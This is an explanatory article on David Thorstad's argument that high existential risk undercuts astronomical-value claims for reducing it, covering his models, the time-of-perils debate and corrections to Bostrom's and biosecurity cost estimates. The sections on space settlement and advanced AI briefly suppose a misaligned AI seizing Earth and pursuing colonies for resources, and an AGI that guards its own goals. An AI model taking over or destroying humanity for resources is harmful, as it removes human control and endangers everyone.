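# David Thorstad's critique of astronomical value estimates for existential risk reduction

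## The claim in dispute and Thorstad's basic model

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many philosophers hold that lowering such risks is among the most valuable things anyone can do, because the future could contain a vast number of lives and a catastrophe would prevent all of them. The philosopher David Thorstad agrees that reducing extinction risk is good but disputes how good it is.

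The usual argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an outcome is good or bad enough, even a tiny change in its probability can matter a great deal. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives. By that estimate, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Calculations like this are a main support for longtermism, the view that the best things we can do today are best mainly because of their effects on the far future.

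Thorstad calls the claim behind such sums the astronomical value thesis, which holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical expected value. Its defenders often also hold existential risk pessimism, the view that existential risk this century is very high. Thorstad uses 20% as an illustrative figure, which is close to other estimates. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk this century at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

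Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the claim that existential risk is high does not support the claim that reducing it is astronomically valuable, even though large threats usually deserve more attention than small ones. In his models, a higher risk never raises the value of reducing it and usually lowers it. In a guest post of the same name on an Oxford ethics blog, he points out that alarming forecasts would therefore weaken the case for working on existential risk, while sceptics who insist that the danger is small would strengthen it.

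Thorstad grants expected value theory and totalism, the view that adding good lives makes the world better in proportion to their number and quality. Other critics of longtermism attack these premises, but Thorstad grants them so that his argument might persuade someone who holds them.

Thorstad received his doctorate from Harvard in 2020, worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute until 2023 and now teaches at Vanderbilt University, according to *David Thorstad*, his profile page at MINT, a research group he is affiliated with. The institute published the first version of the argument in March 2022 as a working paper, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Thorstad adapted it that August for a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew a long and useful discussion, and the revised paper appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023 as *High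 risk, low reward*. A companion working paper, Thorstad (2023), *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, was published in the journal *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts with a model he adopted from Ord. Thomas Adamczewski had explained it at greater length, and the 2022 working paper credits both men. Adamczewski objected on the forum that the model was Ord's, and *High risk, low reward* credits only Ord.

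The model makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same existential risk, r, given survival up to its start. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after one. Humanity then gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity reaches its end, the expected value of the world is

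v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future of humanity is worth 4v, or four times the value of the present century. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v. Constant risk works just as a discount rate would, because later lives are less likely to happen. This requires no assumption that later lives matter less.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and can do nothing about later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, and the value of the world rises to v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r. Subtract the old value from the new one and what remains is

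value of the cut = fv.

The result does not depend on the initial risk r. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Reducing this century's risk can be worth at most v, the value of removing it altogether.

Although v, the value of one century, is large, the astronomical value thesis has to hold even for actions that reduce the risk very slightly, and for those fv is small. Thorstad's example is an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth. If the century holds ten billion lives, a trillionth of its value is a hundredth of one life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

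Why does r vanish? A more general identity, which Thorstad uses in a proof in the paper's appendix and which he credited on the forum to the mathematician David Holmes, gives the reason. It holds for any action that changes only this century's risk, whatever later centuries are like:

value of the cut = f × r × S,

where S is the expected value of the future, this century included, if we survive the century. (In Thorstad's notation the right-hand side is V[W] × fr/(1 − r), with V[W] for the expected value of the world; dividing V[W] by 1 − r gives S.) The product fr is the extra chance of survival that the action buys, and S is what survival is worth.

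If the risk per century, r, and the value of each century, v, are constant, then the value of surviving this century, S, is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a given proportion is therefore worth the same whatever r is, because a higher r means the cut adds more to the chance of survival but makes survival worth proportionally less. At 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. At 0.2% risk, the same cut adds only 0.02 percentage points, but survival is worth 500v, so the gain is again 0.1v.

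The cancellation depends on applying the same r to every century, but Ord's one in six and the conference's 19% are estimates for this century alone. Someone could accept them and still expect later centuries to be far safer. That view is the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad considers the pessimist's best reply. He first examines three less demanding replies.

### Repairs that leave the problem in place

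Halving a 20% risk could be much harder than halving a 2% risk, so perhaps we should compare absolute reductions, from r to r − f. The extra chance of survival is then f, and the value of the reduction is f × S, or fv/r. This is worse for the pessimist, because a one-percentage-point reduction is worth only 0.05v at 20% risk, compared with 0.5v at 2%. The ceiling is still v, because f can't exceed r.

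A more promising repair drops the assumption that every century is worth the same. Future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad first lets value grow linearly, so that the Nth century is worth Nv, and then quadratically, so that it is worth N²v. An appendix adds cubic growth, N³v, the pattern one might expect if humanity spread through space in all directions at a fixed speed and settled every habitable planet on the way. The value of a cut f in this century's risk becomes fv/r under linear growth, fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth and fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ under cubic growth. For a cut of 10%, the figures are these:

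| Value of later centuries | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 7.5 × 10⁷ v | 7.5 × 10¹⁰ v |

Growth raises every figure, and the right-hand columns reach astronomical values, but these depend on the optimist's assumption that risk is low. Under quadratic growth, raising the risk per century from 0.2% to 20% divides the value of the cut by about 11,000. Faster growth widens this gap because it places more of the value in distant centuries, which humanity will probably not reach if risk is high. Under cubic growth, the hundredth century is worth a million times the present one, but at 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of surviving through it is about two in ten billion.

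Thorstad names no figure at which value becomes astronomical, and some readers will think that 60.5v from a single 10% cut in risk is plenty. They are right if someone can achieve that cut, but the models don't estimate how much risk a given sum of money removes.

Value that grows at a steady percentage rate can outpace risk. If it grows by 1% per century and risk is 0.1%, for example, the sum is infinite. Thorstad includes a model of this kind but regards indefinite exponential growth as implausible. World output per person, now about $12,000, would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries at 2.1% a year. Welfare also doesn't rise in proportion to output, since a person a million times richer than Thorstad is not a million times better off. Even with exponential growth, pessimism about risk can keep the value of reducing it low. If risk is 20% and value grows by 20% per century, a 10% cut in risk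 is worth only 0.6v.

The last repair lets today's actions reach further ahead. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries is worth Nv in the Simple Model, so an institution that kept humanity perfectly safe for 500 years would be worth five centuries of human life. What if an action could lower the risk in every century, forever? Cutting them all by a fraction f is worth

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r).

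If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of v. A 90% cut is worth 45v, because it lowers the risk to a constant 2% and raises the value of humanity's future from 4v to 49v. The formula has no upper limit, and a 100% cut has infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would achieve one. Assuming that an action could lower risk in every century is already very generous, since few institutions last for centuries and the one responsible would have to survive, or leave successors, for as long as there are people.

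### Could value rise fast and then level off?

Readers of the forum post quickly noticed a weakness in the growth models. Value in these models grows along a smooth curve from the present century, so the large values arrive late, when constant risk has made survival very unlikely. One commenter thought this shape was wrong because a civilisation bent on using resources could expand extremely fast and then run out of places to go. Value would then rise steeply and level off, as in a logistic (S-shaped) curve. Based on the share of the sun's energy that humanity now uses, the commenter estimated that the present century's value is less than a billionth of the long-run value per century.

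Thorstad replied that he had not considered logistic growth, and invited the commenter to work it out. He gave a fuller answer to another reader, who had proposed cubic growth. He said that cubic growth is a strong assumption that many economics journals would reject on sight, and that it still does not make the value of reducing risk astronomical. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the identity makes the value of the cut one-fortieth of the value of the world. The cut is therefore worth 60.5v under cubic growth, about 1,085v if value grows with the fourth power of time, and about 24,000v if it grows with the fifth. A slightly more optimistic assumption about risk would raise the value as much as a large increase in growth.

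That answers the reader who wanted cubic growth. It does not answer the one who wanted a plateau, and the identity can show why. Suppose that value stays at v for K centuries, counting this one, then jumps to a level M times as high and stays there, with risk constant throughout. Working out S and multiplying by fr gives

value of the cut = fv × [1 + (M − 1)(1 − r)ᴷ].

If M is the commenter's one billion, r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk reduction is worth about 80 million v when the jump comes next century. It is worth about 11 million v if the jump comes after ten centuries, roughly 1,400v after fifty, and 0.12v after a hundred, which is hardly more than in the Simple Model. If r were 0.2%, the reduction would still be worth about 82 million v after a delay of a hundred centuries.

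The objection works if the boom is large and comes soon. Even a pessimist who thinks risk will stay at 20% per century forever can accept the astronomical value thesis if they expect value to rise a billionfold within ten centuries. Independent modelling gives a similar result. In *How bad would human extinction be?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán (2023) extended the model with further patterns of growth. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of that research, only cubic and logistic growth gave risk reduction astronomical value.

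The remaining disagreement is about the future of civilisation. Thorstad's appendix gives reasons to doubt cubic growth that also apply to any boom in space. Demographic models project a shrinking population. A spacefaring people would have to be aggressively set on expansion to send settlers in every direction at once and keep doing so for centuries, and the expansion would need to start soon. One can add that the extra energy would have to support vastly more lives, or much better ones, for value to grow with it. These are good reasons to think an early billionfold boom unlikely, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a boom after ten centuries would make the 10% cut worth about 10,000v. The value stays modest only if that chance is far smaller, and nothing in the appendix shows that it is.

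### How far the claim goes

Thorstad's conclusion is narrower than the title *High risk, low reward* might suggest. He allows that reducing existential risk could be "on the current margin, quite valuable", and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. A value of fv is modest only by the standard of the astronomical value thesis. An action that removed one percent of this century's risk would be worth a hundredth of the century's entire value, which few charities could match.

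Some measures may also be cheap and effective enough to be justified by their benefits to people already alive. The models barely affect that case because it does not depend on humanity having a long future. For example, preventing a pandemic to save the present population can be worthwhile even if constant risk makes a long future unlikely.

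## The time of perils: what it requires and whether to expect it

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that a civilisation which invents world-altering technology enters a "time of perils". Some learn to limit what they do and come through it, while others perish. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity faces high existential risk now, but if we survive, the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

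### How short and how safe

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models a perilous period of N centuries, including this one, each with risk r. Risk then falls permanently to q. Each century is still worth v. Applying the Simple Model at the lower risk gives the value of a safe future, Vₛ = v(1 − q)/q, which is about 10,000v if q is 0.01%.

The general identity from the previous section, f × r × S, gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f. If humanity survives this century, it has gained v, it may gain more from the perilous centuries that remain, and it reaches safety with probability (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. So

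S = v[1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹] + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × Vₛ.

The terms in square brackets add up to [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r. Multiplying S by fr gives

value of the cut = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × Vₛ.

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the perilous period, and it is always less than fv, the Simple Model's answer. Any astronomical value must therefore come from the part containing Vₛ. That part multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, and the value of what lies beyond them. It is large only if the perilous period is short and the post-peril risk is very low. With r at 20%, a 10% cut is worth the following:

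| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

One sentence in the paper pairs 160v with a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the paper's table give 0.01%. Thorstad allows that 160v may become astronomical if later centuries are worth more than this one. Lowering the risk per century from 20% to 1% after the perils would be a great achievement, but the cut in this century's risk would still be worth only 1.6v. If the perils last fifty centuries, the post-peril risk hardly matters, because humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving them.

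Thorstad compares a dangerous weekend with a dangerous year. Suppose you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and can expect a long and happy life if you survive. It would make sense to spend a great deal on improving your odds. If the same daily danger lasts all year, your chance of surviving is about 4 in 10³⁶, and you would do better to make the time you have as pleasant as possible.

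If the perilous period is short, greater pessimism about current risk can raise the value of a proportional cut, as a commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum post pointed out. In the earlier models, it never did. The factor r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ rises with r until r = 1/N and then falls, so if the perilous period lasts two centuries, the value of the cut rises until risk reaches 50% per century. In that case, with post-peril risk at 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth about 20v when current risk is 2%, 160v when it is 20% and 250v when it is 50%. At Ord's estimate of one in six, more pessimism lowers the value only if the perilous period lasts longer than six centuries.

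Thorstad's claim that lower estimates of risk strengthen the case for reducing it is therefore wrong for anyone who expects a short time of perils and measures cuts as a proportion of the risk. The claim still holds for cuts measured in percentage points. With two perilous centuries, removing one percentage point of risk is worth about 80v if the risk is 20% and 98v if it is 2%.

So a pessimist needs risk to fall roughly two-thousandfold, from 20% to 0.01%, within perhaps ten centuries. Why expect that?

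### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise enough to handle that power, and Ord agrees. If they are right, growing wisdom might end the danger. Bostrom has written that an optimist could expect the "sanity level" of humanity to rise this century as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals become no better.

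Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would bring risk down so far. He considers how much two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience, could help. A united humanity would act for everyone, whereas a nation acts mainly for its own people. But several nations already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so unification would multiply the number of people their governments answer to by at most twenty. He concludes that reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to them. He thinks patience is no more promising. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make a government somewhat more patient, but voters may well reject one that is far more patient than they are.

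The twentyfold figure is less of a limit than it looks, because it measures how much more a united government would care and is little guide to how much it could do. Unity would also remove the rivalry between states, and if arms races and wars cause much of the risk, ending them could lower it by far more than a factor of twenty. One forum commenter thought that people organised in new ways could build institutions robust enough to bring lasting safety, but added that the social technology for this is far out of reach. Thorstad grants that some virtue, or several together, might be enough, but he complains that nobody has made the argument, and he seems right about that.

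### Growing wealth

Economists have offered a more precise mechanism. As a society gets richer, people gain less welfare from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so spending on safety becomes more worthwhile. Some economists expect pollution to rise and then fall as incomes grow for this reason, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2020) extended the idea to existential risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

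His model divides the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods, C, and one that makes safety goods, H. The output of each depends on its workers and its technology. Existential risk at time t is

δₜ = δ̄ Cₜᵋ Hₜ⁻ᵝ,

where δ̄, ε and β are constants. Risk rises with consumption, at a rate set by ε, and falls with safety output, at a rate set by β. A society that allocates its workers and researchers optimally moves them steadily towards safety as it grows. Risk may rise for centuries, but then falls exponentially towards zero, provided that ε is not too large compared with β and the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. If risk grows too fast with the size of the economy and research yields too little, catastrophe is eventually unavoidable.

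A risk that keeps falling is better than one that settles at a low level. If risk began at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If the risk instead stayed at 0.01% per century, the probability of an eventual catastrophe would be 1.

Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but he has two objections. The first is that most pessimists worry about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), and these risks grow with technology more than with consumption. Replacing consumption with technology in the risk equation wouldn't solve the problem, because technology drives both the consumption and safety sectors and Aschenbrenner's proofs would no longer apply. The second is that safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, more labour alone can't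 stop a large asteroid, and Ord himself thinks that research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea, because the same technology could steer one towards Earth.

Thorstad also doubts that societies will spend optimally. Safety is a global public good, so each country prefers to leave the cost to others, and short election cycles discourage spending for the distant future. Pessimists can hardly dismiss this, since they complain that the world neglects existential risk. The researcher Carl Shulman had made much the same criticism, objecting that Aschenbrenner treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. A commenter quoted Shulman's criticism beneath *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the paper.

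Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) later reworked the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and their version answers much of the objection about technology. In it, the risk comes from technologies themselves. Faster development may temporarily raise the risk in each period, but humanity spends less time at each level of technology and sooner reaches the wealth at which people will pay for safety. In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that stagnation is not safe if any dangerous technology already exists. The rate of growth that minimises risk is therefore usually above zero, and may be high.

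The objection about safety spending remains. In 2024 the modelled fall in risk still depended on "optimal policy", and in 2025 it depended on the willingness of "a planner" to pay for safety. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology even without a planner. That is a reason to prefer fast growth to slow, but it does not show that risk will fall two-thousandfold under the governments we have.

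### Settling other planets

If humanity lived on many planets, one disaster would be less likely to kill everyone. Sagan concluded that every civilisation must travel into space to survive, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković defends the same view. Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect us from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters. But Ord puts natural risk at one in ten thousand over the next century, against one in six for all existential risk, so removing natural risk altogether would barely reduce the total risk that the pessimist expects.

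The larger dangers could follow us to other planets. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over Earth but be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that terrorists who could infect everyone on Earth could not get their pathogen to Mars. Ćirković points out that a civilisation spread over many light years would have years of warning before a catastrophe arrived. Thorstad replies that such a civilisation is many millennia away. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the value in the table is only 3v, even with a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

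Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, answers that only a few settlements would need to survive. Some groups would leave Earth to escape its civilisation and would cut off contact to protect themselves. A misaligned AI or harmful ideology sent as a signal has no effect unless someone receives it, and distance makes war difficult and pointless. Such settlements might guard themselves with their own superintelligent AI, or give up modern technology and live in Neolithic conditions.

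Some commenters on his post were not persuaded. One, writing as titotal, doubted that a high-risk humanity would last long enough to settle other star systems. Rendall appealed instead to ten settlements within the solar system and said that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. Titotal replied that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that an AI that destroyed humanity on Earth to get all available resources would want Pluto's too. Another commenter noted that life on another planet probably requires technology at least as good as ours, which counts against the Neolithic colony.

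These exchanges concern whether the risks to different settlements are correlated. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20% risk, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But for total risk to fall to 0.01%, catastrophes able to reach every settlement could account for at most 1/2,000 of today's 20% risk. Settlement would help greatly against laboratory accidents and nuclear war. Isolated colonies might be safe from an intelligent enemy, but Rendall gives no reason to be as confident of this as a 0.01% risk would require, and he grants that expansion could create new existential risks.

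### Advanced AI

Many pessimists think AI is the most likely route out of the time of perils, but *High risk, low reward* mentions it only in a footnote. There Thorstad cites Bostrom's suggestion that AI could place civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, and says that assessing it depends on questions too difficult to settle in a paper. On the forum, he agreed that if the other arguments fail, it matters even more whether the argument from AI succeeds.

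The case that longtermists most often cite is a forum comment by Shulman (2022), *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, which argues that existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Ryan Greenblatt pointed to it when Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked for a reply to the objection about continuing risk. Shulman expected wealth and technology to protect us from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological threats, and neutral countries could live through a nuclear winter. Short local supply chains would recover quickly, and space settlements would survive disasters elsewhere. Aligned AI (AI that shares our goals) would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions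 of years. The world would change until it reached some such stable state, and then stay there. Shulman thought this more than 50% likely.

In the discussion under *The discount rate is not zero*, the essay he was answering, one reader questioned the argument, suspecting that bad actors with misaligned AI would leave a risk of 1–5% per century. The reply was that a rogue AI is dangerous while it has room to grow, but that a newcomer would be hopelessly outnumbered once trillions of aligned systems held the solar system's resources. The same discussion puts the remaining risk at about one in a million per century. At that level, with two perilous centuries, Thorstad's 10% cut would be worth about 16,000v.

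But the essay itself warned that AI might start out aligned and become misaligned later, so that the need for protection would never end. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe how a system might avoid this. An artificial general intelligence tasked with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare its current goals with the originals. In space, distance might also help control last, because a group that holds a star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker. They think civilisation is at least as likely to lock in values or institutions this century, entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, as it is to go extinct.

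This supports the permanence that the time of perils hypothesis needs, but an AI order that ended the time of perils would have to be good as well as safe and lasting. A lasting global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the whole future 5% worse, which is a net loss.

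On the forum, Thorstad doubted that a fall in risk would be permanent. He asked why today's dangerous technologies or reckless leaders should be the last. Risk might fall by four orders of magnitude and still rise again occasionally. In the model, if post-peril risk is 0.01% but returns to 20% for one century in every twenty, the safe future is worth about 98v instead of 10,000v, and the value of the 10% cut falls from 160v to 1.6v.

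He conceded, though, that a permanent fall is harder to defend without superintelligent AI, so this doubt is weakest against Shulman, whose AI police are meant to prevent such flare-ups. The remaining questions are whether anyone will build AI this capable and whether it will be aligned. Thorstad told forum readers that he was working on the first question. A commenter on Mathers's post pointed out that many people who work on AI risk are very pessimistic about alignment, so they can't also count on aligned AI to make the future safe.

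### Is a fall in risk unlikely from the outset?

In the 2022 forum thread, Thorstad also argued that the time of perils hypothesis has a very low prior probability. It requires that risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, and will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that. Without a specific argument that risk will fall this way, he said, one might give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, or even in a billion.

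One commenter replied that every alternative is strange too. Risk can't always have been 20% per century, since our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries and would have had almost no chance of lasting so long. So a pessimist must believe that risk was low and has jumped. This jump accounts for most of what is surprising about a time of perils, and the pessimist already accepts it. The commenter saw no reason to think risk much more likely to stay high than to fall again. People who survive a gunshot or a game of Russian roulette usually return to something like their former risk of death, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four risk repeatedly.

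Another participant defended Thorstad, arguing that he targets a narrower claim than "low later", namely that risk will fall soon and very far. The participant added that if risk is trending upward, or if sudden changes are rare, high risk now suggests high risk later. The commenter admitted overlooking some of these patterns, but still thought that priors alone could justify at most 90% to 99.9% confidence against the hypothesis. The commenter also granted that risks seldom fall far *below* their old level, which counts against the extreme safety that the argument needs.

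A millionfold presumption against the hypothesis seems far too strong when nobody knows which patterns are the right comparison. Both sides also left out most of the evidence. As Thorstad's defender pointed out, existential risk depends largely on technology, so a guess about how that risk will change has little value if it ignores technology.

Another argument on the thread was that expected risk should fall over time in any case, because each century humanity survives is evidence that it lives in a safer world. Suppose we think permanent risks of 20% and 0.01% per century are equally likely. Our average estimate is about 10% now, and after ten centuries of survival it would be about 2%. This does not support the astronomical value thesis. Risk is constant in both worlds, so the Simple Model applies, and cutting risk by a fraction f is worth fv in each, since neither world combines a large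 risk to reduce with a long future.

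## Three corrections to published estimates

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad turns from general models to published estimates. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. Thorstad argues that many such estimates overstate the value of reducing existential risk by orders of magnitude because they mishandle cumulative risk, background risk or population.

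### Bostrom's hundred million lives

Bostrom reaches his figure of 10¹⁶ future lives by assuming that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years at a steady population of one billion, living a hundred years each. He calls the figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, as he considers, then saves 10⁸ of those lives in expectation.

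Thorstad replies that the calculation makes sense only for cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe during the whole billion years. If the risk per century is r, humanity's chance of surviving all ten million centuries is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to fall to about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper gives 1.6, which would make the chance eleven times higher.) Pessimists' estimates of the risk this century are roughly a hundred thousand times higher than that r. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction is enormous, and adds that people alive today can do little about risk a million centuries from now.

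This confuses what must be true of later centuries with what the action must achieve. An action that lowers only this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁻⁸ × S, where S is the value of surviving the century, now counted in lives. To get Bostrom's 10⁸, S must be close to 10¹⁶, so later centuries must be almost perfectly safe, with a risk well below one in ten million each, though the action doesn't have to make them safe. At a constant risk of 20% per century, S is only five billion lives, and the same action saves fifty lives instead of a hundred million.

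A reader of the blog version gave an example in which humanity has a 1% chance of lasting the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the 1% to 1.01% adds 10⁻⁸ to the chance of lasting a billion years, without changing the risk in any later century. Thorstad answered that a constant rate can serve as a rough average when risk doesn't vary much. He said that anyone who expects risk to decline should argue for it, since assigning a probability to a model is not an argument.

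Ord defended Bostrom in comments on Thorstad's forum post announcing the paper. He agreed that lasting a billion years requires an average risk of roughly one in a billion per year, but pointed out that the nautilus has survived for 500 million years, so risks that low do occur. He argued that Bostrom needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that humanity's risk falls to that level. But a one-in-a-million chance of Bostrom's future adds only about a hundred lives to the value of the risk reduction. To reach a hundred million, humanity must be nearly certain to become that safe, or the future must be far larger, like the 10⁵² people considered by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

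Ord also objected to the word "mistakes". Thorstad's title alludes to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", in which the philosopher Derek Parfit criticised calculations built into common-sense morality, such as the view that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of the good the group does. Thorstad instead does the same expected value calculation as Bostrom with different assumptions about risk and population, and Ord thought these assumptions were more misleading than the ones Thorstad criticised. Ord is right about the label, and Thorstad grants that Bostrom's claim is "not strictly speaking false". But the assumption determines whether the answer is fifty lives or a hundred million, and Bostrom doesn't state it in his calculation.

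They agree that lasting safety would be hard to achieve. If humanity needs an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. Each would be making sacrifices mostly for its successors, and could not monitor them or punish them for taking more risk. Ord suggests a constitution for humanity that allows each generation a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. Thorstad asks whether such coordination is feasible, and how an agreement could ethically bind people who had no say in it.

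### The price of biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered a plan to bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to international standards. They put the cost at $250 billion for a century of protection and assumed that it would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. The cost of each life-year saved is then

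C/(N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion, N is the number of such extinctions to expect in a century without the plan, L is the 10¹⁶ life-years that each would destroy, and R is the 1% cut. The figure for L comes from ten billion people living on for roughly a million years.

They estimated N in three ways. Model 1 uses the 2008 Oxford survey, in which participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. They based Model 2 on the risk that research on dangerous pathogens will cause a pandemic, and assumed that one such pandemic in ten thousand would be an existential catastrophe. For Model 3, they extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. Model 1 gives the lowest cost, between $0.125 and $5 per life-year.

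The value of L assumes that nothing else will destroy humanity in the meantime. Thorstad therefore adds background risk, all the existential risk that the plan leaves unchanged. Let b be the biological risk per century and r the total. If the plan cuts biological risk by 1% in every century, it saves

10¹² × 0.01b/[r(r − 0.01b)]

life-years, where 10¹² is the number of life-years in one century. If it cuts biological risk in this century only, it saves 10¹² × 0.01b/r.

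With total risk at 20%, Thorstad calculates that under Model 1 the cut in risk costs $50 to $200 per life-year if it applies in every century and $250 to $1,000 if it applies in this century alone. His benchmark is about $100 per life-year, based on estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the best global health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. A permanent cut might therefore be more cost-effective than those programmes, but a cut for one century would not.

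The upper figures should be ten times higher. Thorstad gives the low end of Model 1's range as 0.005, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005. With the original ranges, his formulas give these costs per life-year:

| | Original estimate | 20% total risk, cut in every century | 20% total risk, cut in this century | 1% total risk, cut in every century | 1% total risk, cut in this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
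| Model 1 | $0.125–5 | $50–2,000 | $250–10,000 | $0.25–5 | $25–500 |
| Model 2 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $62,500–3.1 million | $31–1,560 | $3,100–156,000 |
| Model 3 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $36,000–100,000 | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |

(For the columns at 1% total risk, biological risk in Model 1 stops at 1%, since it can't exceed the total.)

With 1% total risk and a cut in every century, the costs in Models 2 and 3 are almost the same as the original ones. This match is a coincidence, and it doesn't show that background risk matters only to pessimists. The formula divides by roughly r², and when r is 1%, 1/r² is 10,000, which is also the number of centuries in a million years.

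It is also the wrong comparison. Thorstad writes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked about cutting biological risk in all periods, but they estimated the cost of "1 century's worth of global protection" and counted the catastrophes expected in one century. Their estimates should therefore be compared with the columns for this century. Each life-year then costs about 100 times what they calculated if total risk is 1% per century, and about 2,000 times if it is 20%.

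So Thorstad's first revision was too generous to them, but his charge that they also confused cumulative with period risk fails. They assumed a one-century cut in risk followed by a million safe years, just as Bostrom assumed a billion in his calculation. Ord similarly said he couldn't see how the second mistake was very different from the first.

For a reduction in this century's risk only, the cost simplifies to $25 × r/b, so it depends on the share of total risk that is biological. The cost is below $100 only if biological risk makes up more than a quarter of existential risk, and it can never be below $25. The median estimates from the 2008 conference, 2% for extinction from engineered pandemics and 19% for extinction from any cause, give a cost of about $240.

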